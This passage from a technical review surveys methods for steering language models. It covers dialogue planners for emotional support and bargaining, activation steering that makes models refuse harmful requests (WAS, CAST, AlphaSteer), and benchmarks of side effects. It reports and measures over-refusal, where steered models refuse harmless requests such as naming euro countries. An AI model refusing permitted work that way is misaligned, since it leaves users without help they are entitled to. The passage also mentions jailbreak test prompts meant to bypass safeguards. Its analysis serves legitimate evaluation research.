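A follow-up, *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a portrait of the user to the search. The portrait covers the Big Five personality traits and decision-making style, which GPT-5 expands into a description. The team used such portraits to build 300 simulated users for each task. An anxious person and a confident one may need different strategies for the same problem, and rehearsing with the right portrait is meant to identify which strategy suits the user.

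UP-NRPA also succeeded in 100% of ESConv cases with both language models the team tried. It needed only five rehearsals per search, which suggests that the test has become too easy to distinguish between the methods. DialogXpert, an earlier system in which a trained network picks among strategies proposed by a language model, had already reached 98.8%.

A finer measure than the 100% figure is the average of the judge's values at the end of each conversation, on the same scale from −1 to 1. UP-NRPA averaged 0.798. If every final answer was either "better" or "solved", about 60% were "solved". Two older methods that also use portraits averaged 0.774 and 0.744, so UP-NRPA's lead is small.

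The largest improvement was in bargaining, where the buyer's average gain was 0.687, 56% higher than DialogXpert's 0.439. One passage of the paper describes this increase as a rise in the success rate, but the success rate rose only from 97.5% to 100%.

It is hard to tell how much the portraits contributed, because the other methods were tested with different simulators and often different language models. The search also receives the same portrait that defines the simulated user. With a real person, the system would first have to infer the portrait from the conversation, and could get it wrong.

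Three annotators compared the simple and deeper versions of NRPA-GD only with each other. They found that in support conversations the simple version gave more concrete suggestions and the deeper one showed more empathy. Three annotators with backgrounds in computing compared UP-NRPA with NRPA-GD on 50 samples per task, and preferred UP-NRPA overall for both support and bargaining. Neither comparison included PPDPP or plain prompting, so human evaluation hasn't confirmed the perfect success rates.

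### Tracking what the user believes

A portrait is fixed for the whole conversation, so it doesn't track changes in a person's state of mind. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, Cog-Sim, that tracks the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and current emotion.

A classifier sorts each of the helper's messages into attempts to influence the user, requests for information, and social remarks such as sympathy. Any message can change the user's emotion, but only an attempt to influence can change their beliefs, desires or intentions, and fixed rules limit how much. Reassurance can therefore calm this simulated patient without convincing them that a plan will work. PPDPP's judge cannot record that difference.

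The reward is based on a similar distinction. A language model gives the finished conversation two ratings from 0 to 4, one for emotional improvement (E) and one for how feasible the resulting plan of action is (A). The reward is (E + A) / 8. PPDPP's three-turn conversation about the job would probably get a low A rating because it produced no plan.

Ma and colleagues' other addition concerns who gets the credit, the strategy or the wording. A good choice of strategy can fail because the sentence that carried it out was clumsy. Their method therefore estimates three values: V, the expected reward before the helper does anything, U, the expected reward once it has chosen a strategy, and Q, the expected reward once it has chosen the words as well. Then

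Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

Suppose the estimate V starts at 0.50, rises to 0.60 after the choice to ask a question, and falls to 0.45 because the question is too blunt. The strategy is credited with +0.10 and the wording with −0.15. A method that used only the overall change of −0.05 would learn to ask fewer questions. To estimate these values, the program saves the simulated user's state at some turns, returns to it, and tries several strategies with several wordings of each.

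Unlike PPDPP, which separates the choice of strategy from the wording, this method uses one model, Qwen3-14B, for both. Training changes the model's weights, so this is fine-tuning, not steering with a policy network. Ma and colleagues report that it performed about as well as planning methods built on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Cog-Sim simulated the user in both training and testing, which gives the trained model an advantage over the prompted ones. A language model scored the outcomes.

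### RLVER: training the whole model on simulated feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, drop the list of strategies. They trained all seven billion weights of the open model Qwen2.5-7B so that its replies would make a simulated user feel better. Another language model plays the user, who has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. That model updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

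On the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's general ability changed little. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 77.8% to 76.6%, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

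The best version writes out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the score reached only 61.7, and models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

RLVER and PPDPP learned rather different styles. Human raters found PPDPP's suggestions much better than Ask-an-Expert's, but its comforting worse. RLVER's model learned to praise people and to look for the feeling behind what they had written, and it still rarely gave advice. This would be expected, because its reward is how the user feels at the end, with no penalty for each turn. For the same reason, neither result shows which style suits a distressed person better.

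Training was less effective with a stricter simulated user, which accepted 33% of the helper's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings. Models trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for models trained with the original user. When the test also used the stricter user, they scored 44.7, compared with 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, making a simulator more lifelike can make it less useful for training.

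Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulator works out each one in writing, based on the user's personality, goals and conversation so far. A reader can follow that reasoning, but each score is still a language model's opinion of how someone would feel. The researchers cite earlier work in which the scores correlated with an established questionnaire on relationships. The ratings of the trained models' empathy, insight and other qualities also came from a language model rather than from people.

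RLVER's improvement is far larger than PPDPP's, but Qwen2.5-7B failed most of its conversations before RLVER training, while GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt already succeeded in three quarters of PPDPP's conversations. A fair comparison would use the same base model and simulated users for both methods.

### EIBench: more than comfort

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in four situations where a reply has to take account of someone's feelings: supporting a user in distress, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, building rapport with a stranger, and holding a boundary when the user pushes against it. The benchmark has 213 scenarios for testing and 2,009 for training.

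A simulated user tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Each scenario defines a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. If negative emotion starts at 80, with 30 as the good outcome and 100 as the failure, ending at 55 is halfway to the good outcome and scores +0.5, while ending at 90 is halfway to failure and scores −0.5. The final score is the average of the scores for the two numbers, and the leaderboard multiplies that average by 100.

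All 15 models tested scored below zero on holding a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best support score, +56.5, but scored −14.6 on boundaries. GPT-5.4 scored +49.0 on support and −9.5 on boundaries. In sampled conversations, some models refused rigidly and offered little comfort, while others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern.

EIBench also shows how letting one model play several roles can bias results. Qwen3-Max ranked third of the 15 models when it also played the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. PPDPP's tests used GPT-3.5 as helper, patient and judge, so a similar bias may have raised its scores. It would have raised the scores for plain prompting too, so the gap between the two methods is more reliable than the scores themselves.

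This is the most extensive human check in this line of work. Annotators talked with pairs of unnamed models in the same scenarios and chose the better one, making over 4,000 judgements. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek's (1 is perfect agreement), leaving out each simulator's ranking of itself. The annotators ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, but the simulators ranked it fourth or fifth. Zhu and colleagues think the annotators liked how it sided with the user, in phrases like "let's figure this out together". Agreement on the ranking doesn't confirm the zero point, because a simulated user who is too hard to calm could push every model's score below zero without changing the order.

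Zhu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on the simulator's scores, changing their weights as RLVER does. They used the simulator's turn-by-turn record to work out which replies had helped. For each turn, they average the fall in the negative emotion score and the rise in the relationship score, divide by 100, and subtract the mean for that conversation. For example, if the values for three replies are 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04 before the subtraction, their mean is 0.04, so the replies get +0.06, −0.06 and 0. They multiply these results by 15 and add them to the credit that every reply gets from the final outcome.

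With this method, the average score of the eight-billion-weight model rose from −22.4 to +22.4. When the user was played by DeepSeek, which the model hadn't trained with, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6. Without the turn-by-turn credit, the score after training was only −4.9. These scores come from simulators and language-model judges, because the human comparisons covered only the 15 existing models. The same kind of credit might help a policy network like PPDPP, whose reward gives the same penalty to every turn before the last.

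After training, the model scored +43.5 for support but only +0.2 for holding a boundary, up from −21.4. When the model held a boundary, the simulated user ended up no more upset than at the start, which may be about as much as one can expect after a refusal.

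## Can it make a model comply or refuse?

A policy network can make a model refuse harmful requests far more often. It is less clear how many harmless requests the model also refuses, because the usual tests of general ability can miss these refusals. A network can also control how closely a model follows an instruction, at least when the instruction is about style.

### Two meanings of "compliant"

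In safety research, a compliant model does what the user asks, so compliance is the opposite of refusal. A company that deploys a chatbot may instead call a model compliant when it follows the company's rules, some of which require it to refuse. In an example from *DIAL* (2026), which describes a way to set how closely a model follows an instruction, the rule is "Do not give investment advice" and a user asks "Should I buy this stock?" The reply "Yes, buy this stock" does what the user asked but breaks the rule, while "I can't pick stocks" keeps the rule by refusing. Using "comply" only for doing what the user asks and "adhere" for keeping to a rule helps separate the two meanings.

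*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals where the model can't know the answer from refusals where answering would be unsafe. Adding a steering vector for either kind generally made models refuse more, though the size of the increase varied widely between model families. The choice of vector also affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

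### Weighted Activation Steering

In *Guiding Giants*, Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025) trained a small network to set how strongly to steer a frozen model towards refusal. They call the method Weighted Activation Steering (WAS) and tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers.

The network runs once per prompt. It reads the activations at the prompt's last token from the last third of the layers, which in this model means ten layers of 4,096 numbers each. With 1,024 hidden units, the network has about 42 million weights, or half a percent of the base model's eight billion. It outputs a strength s for the prompt and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer. For every token of the reply, the program then adds this to the activation at each layer:

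Δh = s · w · 2 · d

Here d is a fixed refusal direction of length 1, and 2 is an overall strength that the researchers chose on validation data. With w = 0.5, the two possible cases look like this:

| | s | s × w × 2 | Total over 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that looks harmful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| Prompt that looks harmless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The last column shows how a push of 0.9 can build up. It is calculated as if later layers pass each addition on unchanged, which is only approximately true.

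Hegazy and colleagues computed d by averaging the model's output vectors for refusing phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize" and subtracting the average for agreeing phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course". Adding d therefore favours the refusing words, most directly at the last layer.

Training is by regression and gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight:

L = ½ · mean of (s − 1)² over harmful prompts + ½ · mean of s² over harmless prompts

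The steered model generates no text during training, so the network never gets feedback on whether steering produced a refusal. The network learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the fixed direction steers the model toward refusing. WAS still counts as a policy network by the three-part test.

These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. ToxicChat contains prompts that real users sent to chatbots, and AdvBench is a standard set of harmful requests. The jailbreak prompts come from public websites and are meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Inference-Time Intervention is an older method that adds fixed vectors at selected points inside the layers.

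| | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.0% | 12.2% | 91.5% |
| Conditional activation steering (CAST) | 46.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.6% | 68.9% | 89.1% |
| WAS | 93.0% | 78.9% | 98.8% |

The unsteered model already refused most AdvBench prompts, so steering could not raise its refusal rate much. Mistral 7B, another open model, refused 10.2% of AdvBench prompts without steering and 98.2% with WAS. However, a smaller Llama model with one billion weights refused more jailbreak prompts with Inference-Time Intervention (87.2%) than with WAS (78.0%).

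Hegazy and colleagues' method of detecting refusals may have raised these figures. Their detector first looked for the same phrases they used to build d, including ordinary ones such as "I don't" and "designed to". Steering makes those phrases more likely even in replies that aren't refusals. GPT-4o then judged the less obvious cases, which should have caught some of the errors.

The ToxicChat figure is also hard to interpret. ToxicChat is designed for testing toxicity detectors, so it includes harmless prompts, and refusing 93% of the whole collection would be a fault. Hegazy and colleagues describe their test prompts as toxic but don't say how many they used or how they chose them. Some toxic prompts are also more vulgar than dangerous. In the paper's one full example, a user asks for a chatbot character obsessed with sex. The unsteered model complies and the steered one declines. Whether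 that is an improvement depends on the product's rules.

### Does it leave harmless prompts alone?

WAS seems to do little damage on ordinary requests. AlpacaEval compares two models' answers to everyday instructions, and the steered Llama-3.1-8B won 49.8% of comparisons with the unsteered model, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If steering had made the model refuse an extra 10% of these instructions and lose all of those comparisons, it would have won only about 45%. The result is therefore consistent with a few extra refusals, but not many.

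Scores on standard tests of ability fell slightly or not at all. They went from 77.6% to 77.1% on school mathematics and from 63.0% to 60.8% on general knowledge (MMLU), and stayed at 73.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Mistral 7B's HellaSwag score fell more, from 69.8% to 65.4%.

Hegazy and colleagues also varied the overall strength, which is normally 2:

| Overall strength | ToxicChat refusals | AlpacaEval wins |
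|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 42.1% |

AlpacaEval scores decline at overall strengths of 3 and 4, so s must be nonzero for some harmless prompts. If s were exactly 0 for all of them, multiplying it by a larger strength would change nothing. At a strength of 2, the steering on these prompts is apparently too weak to show up in the scores.

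None of these tests shows how often the model refuses harmless prompts. A harm detector is most likely to misjudge harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, but none of the tests focuses on them.

### Do the layer weights do anything?

Hegazy and colleagues describe the layer weights, w, as learned, but the loss contains only s, as the paper's appendix confirms. Adjusting the output units that produce w doesn't change s, so training presumably leaves those units close to their random starting values. The researchers argue that the weights are learned indirectly, because w and s share a hidden layer. The shared layer does make the weights vary with the prompt, but training doesn't favour variation that helps.

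Random starting values usually centre on 0, which the network's final sigmoid function turns into a weight of 0.5. The trained network's average weight was 0.509, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weights are what an untrained output would give. The appendix describes peaks at particular layers for particular kinds of harm as signs of specialisation, but randomly connected units would also give some layers higher weights than others and respond differently to different prompts.

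However, when the researchers used a simpler network that predicts only s, with every layer weight fixed at 0.5, refusals on ToxicChat fell from 93.0% to 71.8%. If the learned weights were only noise around 0.5, fixing them there should have changed little. But the weights may have been random and happened to produce more refusals, or the simpler network may have given lower values of s.

Another experiment makes it seem more likely that s differed. Steering only the last ten layers with the full network still produced 81.2% refusals. The highest average weight in the appendix is 0.65, so for the same s, those ten layers would together receive less than half the push that 32 layers receive at a weight of 0.5. It would be odd for the weaker push to produce more refusals unless s differed. Shuffling the weights among the layers and measuring refusals again would help settle this, as would retraining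 from several random starts.

### Harm, or just a different dataset?

The harmful training prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of short instructions such as "Create two questions related to computer networking." A network could distinguish the two by their form without learning about harm. It would then steer strongly on conversational prompts and leave short instructions unchanged, which fits both the high refusal rate on ToxicChat and the unchanged score on AlpacaEval.

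The AdvBench results are evidence that the network doesn't rely only on how a prompt is written. The prompts are short instructions, closer in form to Alpaca's, yet WAS raised Mistral 7B's refusals on them by 88 points. The small loss in mathematics also suggests that the network doesn't steer strongly on every prompt unlike Alpaca's. It has probably learned something about harm, but these results don't show how much it still depends on form. A better training set would pair harmful and harmless prompts written in the same way.

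### CAST: a rule in place of a network

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which makes a similar decision with a rule. It uses one vector, c, to recognise a kind of prompt and another, v, to produce refusal:

h′ = h + f · α · v

f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, the program measures how closely the activation at one layer lines up with c and compares the result with a threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, one of the models tested, the check happens at layer 7 and the refusal vector switches on when the similarity is below 0.048. If it switches on, it stays on for the whole reply.

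Lee and colleagues computed c as the main direction in which activations differ between 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether to trigger refusal above or below that threshold. They tested on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Here "always" means adding v for every prompt.

| Refusal rate | Harmful: unsteered | Always | CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Always | CAST |
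|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Without a condition, the refusal vector makes a model nearly useless. In one example, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, but incorrectly, because the first country it named was the European Union.

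CAST's main test has the same weakness as WAS, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. A second experiment partly fixes this. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts for each of five topics while keeping their structure, so that "Write three adjectives that describe a day" also became "Write three actions for a heist" and "Write three aspects of copyright law". CAST could still make the model refuse prompts on a chosen topic. GPT-4o's style might help to separate the rewritten prompts from the originals, but it can't explain how CAST told crime from law, because GPT-4o wrote both sets.

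A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one, so that a health assistant refuses everything that isn't about health, which is what the company means by adherence. Reversing a condition worked better for distinctive topics like hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap more with other subjects. With WAS, a new rule would require new training prompts and retraining.

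Both methods set the steering strength after the model reads the prompt and before it writes the reply. WAS can vary the strength, whereas CAST steers fully or not at all. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST's trigger often failed to fire, especially in a small Gemma model, so toxicity fell only a little however strong the vector was. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem. CAST treated mathematics problems as harmful and scored 0% on the same school mathematics test on which it scored 75.4% for Hegazy and colleagues. These studies all used CAST as a rival to their own methods, and its threshold is easy to set badly. Useful values ranged from 0 to 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but from 0.4 to 0.6 for Zephyr.

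### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and its measured rate depends on both the prompts and the definition of a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and searches the replies for refusing phrases. This is quick, but it could count a helpful reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" as a refusal. *OPIUM* (2026) has a language model judge the replies to 318 harmless prompts, and accepts safe partial answers as well as full ones. The same model could therefore have a higher over-refusal rate on the first measure than on the second.

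Broken text can also be mistaken for compliance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that CAST's push on harmful prompts made the model repeat itself instead of refusing. The judge counted the repetition as compliance, so attacks had a 100% success rate even though the replies contained nothing usable. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts could likewise come from broken text rather than useful answers.

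*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compares harmless prompts with specific harmful ones. It starts from a harmful prompt that a model answered and generates 19 variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours have the same structure as the original prompt, and five reuse its alarming words. With a good method, the model should refuse the variants and answer the neighbours.

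One of the methods they tested was AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues designed to prevent over-refusal. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix M that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λ · Mh

The method first restricts M to directions in which the activations of harmless training prompts have almost no component, so that Mh is close to 0 for those prompts. For instance, if every harmless activation had a 0 in its third position, a matrix that used only that position would give an Mh of 0 for every harmless prompt. The method then fits M within that restriction so that Mh is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts. AdaSteer, another method in the comparison, adjusts its steering strength according to a measure of harmfulness.

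| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Always steered | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |

CAST lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but refusals of harmless neighbouring requests rose from 2.9% to 29.2%. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss this harm. The true rise may be slightly larger, because the classifier that labelled the replies missed more refusals than it wrongly reported when Canesse and colleagues compared its labels with people's.

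AlphaSteer's restriction evidently doesn't cover every harmless prompt. On Llama, its errors came mostly from neighbours that shared the harmful prompt's structure rather than its words. It did much better on the other three models, where 94% to 96% of harmless neighbours were not refused. But on two of those models its MMLU score fell by ten points, so a method can damage general ability even when it refuses few harmless prompts.

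Canesse and colleagues didn't test WAS, so how often it refuses such neighbours is unknown.

### DIAL: adherence by degrees

WAS and CAST each serve a rule fixed in advance. The network in *DIAL* reads the rule as text, and the user sets how closely the model should follow it with a number, α. The definition of α starts from two sets of probabilities for the next word: the base model's without the instruction, and its probabilities with the instruction in the prompt. The target combines them:

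p_α(w) ∝ p_without(w)^(1 − α) · p_with(w)^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction, and higher ones exaggerate it. Suppose the model is about to answer the question about the stock, and the rule against investment advice changes its probability of starting with "No" from 0.2 to 0.8:

| α | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no instruction) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
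| 1 (ordinary prompting) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Computing the target directly means running the base model twice for every token. DIAL trains a network of about 20 million weights to produce nearly the same result in one run. During training, the steered model writes replies with α between 0.5 and 2, and its probabilities at each token are brought closer to the target. Training needs only instructions and requests, not example answers or a reward. It took about four hours on one graphics processor for Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion weights.

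At each token, the network takes as input the instruction, the current activation h and the 16 most recent steered activations. It outputs a direction u and a threshold τ, which depends on α. If u · h is below τ, the program moves h along u until u · h reaches τ; otherwise it leaves h unchanged. For example, with τ = 5 and u · h = 3, it adds 2u. The network also controls how much the activation's length may change. Unlike WAS, it can therefore steer strongly at one token and not at all at the next.

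Learning the threshold for each level matters because increasing the steering strength alone may not give gradual control. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the scaling factor acted almost like an on/off switch, while changing the number of steered layers had a smoother effect.

DIAL can adjust style gradually. Language models scored how strongly Gemma-2-9B's replies expressed a persona, such as being humorous, from 0 to 100. The score was 12.0 without instructions, 76.4 at α = 1 and 91.4 at α = 2, close to the 92.5 from ordinary prompting. Asking in words for a particular level of adherence to the persona didn't give the same fine control.

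DIAL did less well on instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a particular format. With ordinary prompting, Gemma followed all the instructions in 72.8% of prompts, but with DIAL at α = 2 and no instruction in the prompt, it did so in only 53.8%. Combining the two raised the rate to 77.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combination reached 78.0% at α = 0.5 but fell to 71.2% at α = 2, below the 73.6% for prompting alone. So a developer with a firm rule should still put it in the prompt, and a high α may make the model less likely to follow it.

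The main experiments didn't include rules that require refusal, and the investment example is only an illustration. Partial adherence is also likely to be a bigger problem for such rules. A model that half-follows "Keep it short" gives a medium-length reply, which a user may well want. If it half-follows a ban on investment advice, it might hint cautiously about the stock, or sometimes refuse and sometimes give a recommendation, and the company would probably count both as breaches.

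## How reliable is the steering, and what does it damage?

If the base model follows instructions well, a written prompt usually adds a trait with less damage than a trained network does. A network can push the trait further, but this does some damage to the model's other abilities. Training a network is most clearly worthwhile when the hard part is deciding which instruction to give.

### Prompts, vectors, networks and fine-tuning

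Researchers who propose a steering method usually choose the task and set up the rival methods themselves. *AxBench* (2025) offered common ground, with 500 concepts to steer towards and the same scoring for prompting, fine-tuning and changes to activations. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

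O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that is fluent (2) and expresses the concept clearly (2) but only loosely addresses the question (1) gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0.

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, reporting that steering with sparse autoencoder features performs nearly as well as low-rank adapters if a supervised procedure selects and labels them.

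Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, extended the comparison with a test suite called SteerScope. They ran 23 methods on two of Google's instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The methods that needed training data used these pairs.

Three of the learned methods in SteerScope count as policy networks by the three-part test. A-PSR is designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. At every layer, it learns a direction and a gate that sets the strength at each token based on the activation. HyperSteer uses a network that takes a description of the concept and the activations and produces a steering vector. FLAS moves the activation in several small steps, each computed by a network.

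These are the changes from unsteered Gemma-2-9B on English instructions for 50 concepts. Each adjustable method ran at the strength that gave its best average overall score.

| Gemma-2-9B | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
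| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The best network beat the best prompt on this score, including on the smaller model (0.95 against 0.84). Full fine-tuning gained 0.59 on the larger model, though on only 15 concepts. The sparse autoencoder barely worked, but Yang and colleagues did not use Jørgensen and Hansen's selection procedure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

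A-PSR's lead depends on enough training data. When Yang and colleagues cut the data from 144 labelled answers per concept to 24, A-PSR's gain on the larger model was 0.91, less than the 1.06 from the written prompt, which needs no examples. On the smaller model, the gains were 0.63 for A-PSR and 0.79 for the prompt.

These scores are limited evidence about style for two reasons. First, the concepts come from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, and working a subject into an answer is a different task from making the answer warmer. Second, the judge is only moderately reliable. In AxBench's own check, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's scores correlated with each other (0.57).

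### Reweighting tokens without a network

SteerScope includes no methods that reweight token probabilities. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including its own method, SWAI, which requires no training. SWAI scores each token by how much more often it appears in, for example, polite requests than in other requests, and gives less weight to rare tokens because their counts are unreliable. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens, picks the 50 with the highest politeness scores and adds 1.5 to their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of getting one of those 50 tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a 40% chance becomes 75%.

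Tests of the steering covered three reading levels and three levels of politeness, and GPT-4o judged which level each text reached. A competing method, DExperts, compares the probabilities that two extra language models assign to each possible next token. One of these models is trained on text with the target trait and the other on text without it.

| Llama-3.1-8B, correct level | Reading level | Politeness |
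|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

Prompting's poor result here is weak evidence against prompting in general, because the base model had no instruction tuning and so had never learned to follow instructions. The other methods may also have been set up poorly. On reading level, DExperts' texts agreed with their targets no better than chance, which would happen if the judge put every text at the same level.

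SWAI's effect seems real. Three human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 78% of its elementary texts, 63% of its intermediate ones and 73% of its advanced ones. They didn't rate the rival methods, so the estimate of SWAI's lead comes from language-model judges. A table of word counts may be enough if a developer wants one fixed trait and has access to the token probabilities, but it provides no way to choose a trait to suit the conversation.

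### Where a network earns its cost

A network can learn to make that decision, though the best evidence comes from mathematics rather than style. In *rSIM*, Chen, Li and Niu (2025) trained a policy network, which they call a planner, to guide a model through a problem. The planner is a language model with an added output layer. Before each reasoning step, it reads the question and the work so far, then picks one of nine strategies, such as self-reflection (checking earlier steps), decomposition (splitting the problem up) or stopping. The base model then continues, guided by a short prompt describing that strategy.

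Training involves both models. The planner earns reward for a correct final answer and for ending with the stop strategy, and loses some in proportion to how often it picks its favourite strategy. The base model earns reward for correct answers and for following the planner. After this joint training, Chen and colleagues attached the planner to other models without training them further. For Llama-3.3-70B, they could compare it with planners that had only a prompt telling them what to do:

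| Accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 77.0% | 90.5% | 68.9% | 32.3% |
| Prompted planner, 3 billion weights | 79.1% | 90.5% | 68.9% | 31.9% |
| Trained planner, 3 billion weights | 86.3% | 92.1% | 72.7% | 41.8% |
| Prompted planner, 70 billion weights | 84.0% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 38.6% |

A prompted planner with three billion parameters hardly helped, but a trained planner of the same size beat a prompted one more than twenty times larger on three of the four tests. The base model could already carry out each strategy, and training taught the small network when to select each one. PPDPP showed the same kind of gain over plain prompting in emotional support, though a smaller one.

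Guidance also increases token use. In Chen and colleagues' tests with smaller Qwen models, it raised a seven-billion-weight model's use from 247 tokens per maths question to 901, though they describe the extra use as not significant. A prompted planner used about as many (935), so the increase comes from giving guidance at every step and not from training the planner.

### What else changes in the model?

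SteerScope's main addition to AxBench is eleven measures of side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instructions that a program can check, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. SteerScope divides the deterioration on each measure by the length of its scale, then averages the eleven results. An average of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

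A-PSR's average damage was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one, for concept gains of 1.20 and 1.30. No method that changes activations, at any strength on either model, expressed the concept more than the written prompt without also doing more damage. To check whether this result depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no such method beat the prompt on both concept and damage. When a few measures carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

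This is good evidence that prompting is hard to beat, but not that it is the right choice for every purpose. The written prompt ran at only one strength, and a developer who needs more of the trait may accept A-PSR's damage to get it. The test is also a little unfair to methods that change activations. On several exams, the program only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so expressing the concept doesn't help. A prompted model may be able to answer these questions normally, while changing the activations can shift the answer itself.

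A policy network could learn not to steer during an exam. SteerScope doesn't test whether a method can decide when steering is unwanted. WAS, for example, makes this decision for harmful and harmless prompts. SteerScope's results therefore measure the damage when the user requests steering on every input. They are weaker evidence about a well-trained network that steers only when needed.

The eleven measures don't always agree. On Gemma-2-9B, methods that did well on most of them were no less likely to refuse harmless requests. Weak steering sometimes improved the smaller model's general knowledge score. Reversing the steering vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain came from what the vector represented, not from slightly disturbing the model.

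### A missing action

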